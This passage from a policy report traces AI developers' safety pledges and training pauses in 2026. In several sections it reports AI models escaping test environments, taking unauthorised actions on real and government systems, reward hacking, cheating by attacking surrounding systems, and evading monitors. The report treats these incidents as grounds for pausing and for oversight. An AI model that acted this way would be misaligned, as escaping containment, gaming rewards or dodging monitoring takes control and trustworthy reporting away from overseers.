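- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The third layer is the closest to Amodei's first step, and he later wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". But an auditor who examined a company's controls once a year would satisfy the accord, and would be of little use for checking whether the company was training a model that week. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or requires it to stop if an auditor finds that its controls have failed.

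The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. For now the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

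The signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor, form the internal team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The accord is the only commitment in this period that several rivals signed together. It commits them to being inspected but includes no promise to slow down, conditional or otherwise.

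### Why nobody had signed a mutual pledge

By the end of September, the heads of the leading American developers had all spoken in favour of slowing down, but they had still not signed anything that would make it happen.

Competition law is part of the reason. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination were legally difficult, and plaintiffs sued several of the companies that same month for allegedly agreeing to slow down. A friendly administration could not remove the risk by itself because, as Felstead notes, state attorneys general are not bound by federal decisions about whom to prosecute, and private plaintiffs can sue as well. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, suggested using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies some protection from antitrust claims when they make voluntary agreements under government supervision. Such an agreement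 could cover shared evaluations and a protocol for coordinated delays.

The accord shows how much rivals can do together when the government hosts them. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who had been wary of giving the companies an antitrust exemption, attended the meeting and is a vice-chair of the task force that agreed on the December dates with them. But a pause would reduce the companies' output, which hiring auditors does not do. Antitrust law also doesn't explain why no company published a precise conditional promise of its own. Such a promise would carry less legal risk than a joint agreement, although after the September lawsuit a cautious lawyer might advise against even that.

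Officials' most common objection was China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese would not. Nobody had a way to verify a Chinese pause, and the two governments had only begun to talk. Trump said he had discussed cooperation on AI safety during his visit to Beijing, and the two countries later agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents.

The objection applies much more to a long pause than to a short one. If the United States is four to eight months ahead, as the AI Futures Project estimated, its companies could stop together for three months and stay in front. To gain the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for without losing the lead, they would have to slow down only a little at each stage, or rely on export controls, which Amodei also wanted, to slow China as well.

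The companies had also not agreed on a trigger, even in draft, though neither obstacle prevented them from doing so. Anthropic had identified the missing parts in June: what starts a pause, what ends it and who judges. The AI Futures Project had suggested some rules that outsiders could check more easily than a general promise to go slower, such as a minimum share of computing power for safety work, or a requirement to make a convincing safety case before continuing. Each rule would burden some companies more than others, so the companies would have had to negotiate which to adopt.

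The offers also lacked a way to start a pause. If two companies each say "we will pause if you pause", both keep their word whether both pause or neither does. In the two-developer game, each promises to pause if the other *signs*, so the second signature starts the pause. Anthropic's June offer was to follow a pause that others had already begun, and Hassabis's answer at Davos had the same form, so someone would have had to add a starting date or pause first.

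## OpenAI and Anthropic hold back training runs (April to December 2026)

Between April and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models or training runs several times because of safety concerns. Most of these pauses followed an incident or a worrying test result. Only OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra were clearly based on a written commitment, and neither company made any of its pauses conditional on what rivals did.

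Most of the training pauses affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Anthropic's November delay affected pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general knowledge and skills from huge amounts of data.

| Case | What stopped | What went on | What prompted it | Written commitment | Length and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
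| Anthropic, April | General release of Mythos Preview | Internal use and access for selected companies | The model's hacking abilities | None that applied | About two months, until Anthropic had a safer version |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Other research and products | The Hugging Face incident | None cited | Two weeks, while OpenAI secured its systems |
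| OpenAI, after the July incident | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs | The incident and concern about Astra | Partly | Until 28 August, under new security and safety requirements |
| OpenAI, August | Work on Astra that lacked stricter security | Work on Astra that had it | A possible Critical ability in cybersecurity | Yes, though OpenAI did not halt everything | Varied by project; Astra's release came on 3 September |
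| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity tests | Other training and products | Unauthorised actions by its models during tests | None cited | Several weeks, until new monitoring was ready |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most advanced models | Existing products | A model's escape from a training environment | None cited | About four weeks, until OpenAI had tightened security |
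| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Existing products | Concern about unauthorised behaviour | None cited | Open-ended when announced |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | Smaller-scale research | A decision to raise its own standards | None cited | At least six weeks, to January |

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, because it feared others might misuse the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Anthropic as the first AI company to restrict a new model in this way, and reported that OpenAI was planning a similarly limited release of a cybersecurity product. Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos to the public in June.

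Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay did not require the wait, because the company had judged that Mythos Preview did not meet its threshold for automated research. Anthropic gave up sales and publicity but kept using the model internally. Amodei's later claim that the wait used up much of Anthropic's lead is therefore more plausible for its commercial lead than for its technical one.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other, less visible sacrifices. In February, the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning after the model showed signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task properly). In April, it began a roughly month-long freeze on changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. It had been producing new environments faster than it could check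 them, and during the freeze it found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The engineers could return only when their teams met strict criteria. This condition resembles an if-then commitment, but Anthropic applied it to its staff's work instead of a model's capabilities.

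### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI's first pause of the summer was on internal access to a model it had trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 20 July, reported that the model had failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not caught, so the company paused access. OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because steps that each looked acceptable could produce an unacceptable result.

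The next day, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which its models had broken out of a test environment. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It also halted research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and reviewed each one before letting it resume.

Smaller training runs continued, partly so that OpenAI could check its new safeguards before restarting the largest one. In a separate post, OpenAI said that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Fortune (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety, which is right not counting the earlier pause in internal use.

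On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It paused any internal work on Astra that lacked stricter security. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. That is broadly correct, although the framework calls for a halt to further development, and OpenAI let some work continue. But OpenAI also acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

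This is the best evidence from 2026 that a written commitment slowed a model's development. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown the commitment caused, because OpenAI was already pausing work after the incident. Anthropic paused similar training that August though no policy required it to, so OpenAI might well have paused without its commitment.

### How OpenAI cleared Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level after all, but that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The company had restarted its large training run four days earlier, about five weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face incident. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

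OpenAI based its decision partly on a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with prohibited cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Other tests, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did.

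OpenAI also added monitors that could stop Astra mid-task, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level.

Astra's large improvement over Sol does not show that it was safe. It still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI was relying on its other safeguards to catch some of them. The cheating test results are reassuring only if Astra did not recognise it as a test. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI had promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model, but its framework left the final decision to the company.

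OpenAI cleared Astra under a framework it was planning to rewrite. In its August statement, OpenAI said the new version would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release. It had already begun to require stronger evidence that a model was behaving as intended throughout training. These changes would fill a gap, because the existing order to halt development did not apply to the models in the Hugging Face incident, which had not reached the Critical level.

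The revision could also weaken the order to halt. OpenAI had written the original when the models it covered were hypothetical. The company now knew which of its models those were and roughly what it gave up by following the order, and it could use that experience to improve the rule or to make it more convenient for itself.

### What Anthropic did meanwhile

On 14 August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. Four days later, OpenAI gave details of its pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging.

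OpenAI and Anthropic had diverged less than it seemed. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, after its models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests. This pause was probably under way when Anthropic said it did not need one. The company could argue that its statement was about developing its most capable models in general, not about particular training environments. Still, outsiders had good reason to think that Anthropic was carrying on as normal.

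Anthropic used the pause to build a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment. It also strengthened the environments, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

The two leading developers had probably both stopped some of their reinforcement learning at the same time. This limited how much either could gain on the other, but it happened without an agreement, and only one had told the public. If OpenAI had known about Anthropic's pause, it might have felt able to pause for longer.

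Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, was still competing for customers and did not hold back its own products in response to OpenAI's caution over Astra. On 1 September, the day OpenAI cleared Astra, Anthropic released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the new versions' safeguards would interrupt 85 percent fewer medical and biology questions. This does not necessarily mean weaker protection, since many of the earlier interruptions had affected harmless requests.

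Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause. She argued that pacing should mean giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who had criticised conditional pauses in 2024, thought humanity would need much more than a temporary pause by one company, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

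Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the pauses a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and thought the companies still lacked serious measures to prevent incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, hoped the companies would act before an incident next time.

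### OpenAI stops again in September

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August after its summer pause, then announced another pause in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted this as the company's second halt in three months.

Condon reported the pause alongside OpenAI's disclosure, hours earlier, that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites during the summer. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's incident report instead linked the pause to the escape of an internal research model from a restricted training environment on 20 September. That explanation is more convincing, although the earlier incidents probably added to the pressure on the company. The model escaped only 23 days after OpenAI had restarted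 its largest run under new requirements, which suggests that the safeguards it introduced over the summer still had serious gaps.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. Its condition for resuming resembles the vague promises of early 2023 more than an if-then commitment, because OpenAI did not say which safeguards it needed or how an outsider could tell they were ready.

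On 28 September, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and cutting off their internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause had lasted about four weeks, twice as long as the general pause in reinforcement learning over the summer.

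### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that its alignment and security were not yet good enough for the next generation of models. It wanted to use the delay mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, and would extend the delay if necessary.

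Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, while smaller-scale research continued. Based on the July staff figures, that is roughly 2 percent of its workforce, though probably a much larger share of its researchers.

Amodei said the delay did not follow an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. If that is true, the delay differs from the training pauses of the summer and early autumn and is close to what Roon had asked for.

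Anthropic had postponed the start of work on its next model, not just a launch. This was the most important part of the announcement, but some reports left it out. The headline and summary of Eadicicco's CNN story mentioned only a pause in the general release of new advanced models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) correctly described a delay in training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported both the training delay and paused launches, which it listed among Anthropic's voluntary measures.

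### Whether Appendix A required the delay

Amodei did not cite Appendix A when he announced the delay. He described Anthropic's new measures as "voluntary and unilateral", which suggests he did not think the policy required them.

Earlier in November, Anthropic had declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, so it might have had to delay if it also had clear evidence of a lead. But Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that believes this could easily conclude that it has no clear and significant lead and therefore need not delay.

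The terms of the delay also differ from those in Appendix A. Amodei gave a minimum length instead of tying the end to a safety argument or the loss of Anthropic's lead. He also did not name a standard for outsiders to judge whether the company was ready to resume. The delay fits better with the non-binding sentence Anthropic added to its policy in April about pausing in other cases.

Anthropic delayed training for safety reasons nine months after dropping its promise to do so unilaterally. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without a binding pledge. But Anthropic could also have ended the delay after a week without breaking any commitment in its policy.

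### What the delay costs

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks would be most of a two-month lead but less than a sixth of a nine-month one. Lotz noted that Amodei made the announcement less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when new investors might have preferred to hear that the next model was on schedule. Some of Anthropic's earlier investors had already wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, according to a report in The Information that Axios cited in August.

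Neither company gave a figure for the cost of its pauses when it announced them. OpenAI said only that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have finished one round of pre-training and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. The METR staff working inside Anthropic could settle the question if they could see when the company had originally planned to start the run and what it did with the computing power instead.

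A third commenter argued that Anthropic had room to slow down because OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn and Chinese developers were falling further behind. This may well have made the decision easier, though Amodei did not give it as a reason. If it did, Anthropic's delay depended in practice on its rivals, even though the delay had no formal condition about them.

### How much time the measures buy

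Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei presented this as a small first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement.

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects of both measures with its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave these median results, along with an estimate for the longer waiting period that Amodei wants to make law:

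| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pre-training | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |

A two-week wait delays dangerous AI by more than a six-week pause does, mainly because the pause happens once and does not stop other research. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving its algorithms and existing models during the pause, and can presumably use some of the spare computing power. When pre-training starts, it can benefit from those improvements.

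The waiting period applies again each time Anthropic builds a better model, and it interrupts the process by which AI speeds up AI research. These delays can add up. Suppose, in a simple calculation separate from the Project's model, that each new model makes research 25 percent faster. During a 14-day wait, researchers working at the old pace do what would have taken them 14 ÷ 1.25 = 11.2 days with the new model, so the wait delays them by 2.8 days. The total delay would be two weeks after five such models and four weeks after ten.

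By the same calculation, if each new model made research only 5 percent faster, a wait would delay progress by only about 16 hours. The measure has the most effect when each model greatly accelerates work on the next, which is the situation Amodei fears.

The Project's estimates depend on some generous assumptions. For the 14-day wait, the Project assumed that Anthropic would keep it up for the whole period in which AI research accelerates. For the 60 to 90-day wait, it assumed that Anthropic would start in January 2027 and wait separately for every incremental improvement to a model. Anthropic promised to wait only for models that advance the frontier, so depending on how it interprets that phrase, it could use smaller improvements immediately. The figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and Lifland thinks the model behind them slightly underestimates the effect of the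 pre-training delay.

Even if two or three days is about right, the delay could also help in ways that figure doesn't measure. Anthropic said it wanted to secure the model and improve its alignment before training it, and its staff get six weeks for that work however quickly the rest of the field advances. On the figures in Li Gan's model of safety research, a developer that put all its computing power into safety for six weeks would reduce the monthly risk of catastrophe by a little over a quarter. Anthropic shifted only some of its staff, a much smaller effort, so any reduction would probably be smaller too.

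The estimate also suggests that Amodei and the Project were measuring different things. Anthropic's next major product might arrive six weeks late, which could hurt its sales, while its technical progress slipped by only a few days. In that case, the company would be giving up very little of its technical lead.

### What Amodei wants the law to require

Amodei also proposed federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and government powers to control the pace of frontier development. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

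In particular, Amodei wants the government to be able to stop the training or use of a model that reaches a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. This is essentially the promise that Anthropic made in 2023 and dropped in February 2026, but it would bind every frontier developer and let the government decide whether to stop. It would also remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise.

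The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen considerably. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter as long. That is understandable, since it slows only Anthropic, while the law would also slow its competitors. But it also shows roughly how long the company is willing to wait when its competitors don't have to.

Lifland supported the assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and agreed that the government should have the power to block models. He expected bitter arguments over its use, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. The Project would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research, which would not require officials to decide whether each model was safe.

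The Project's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risks that small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international agreement. If China refused, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

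Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for the harm they cause. His main objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), was to the idea that careful engineering and moderate caution would be enough. Amodei argued that Anthropic's "race to the top" on safety works best when Anthropic is ahead. Mowshowitz replied that staying ahead also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner, and he considered even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".
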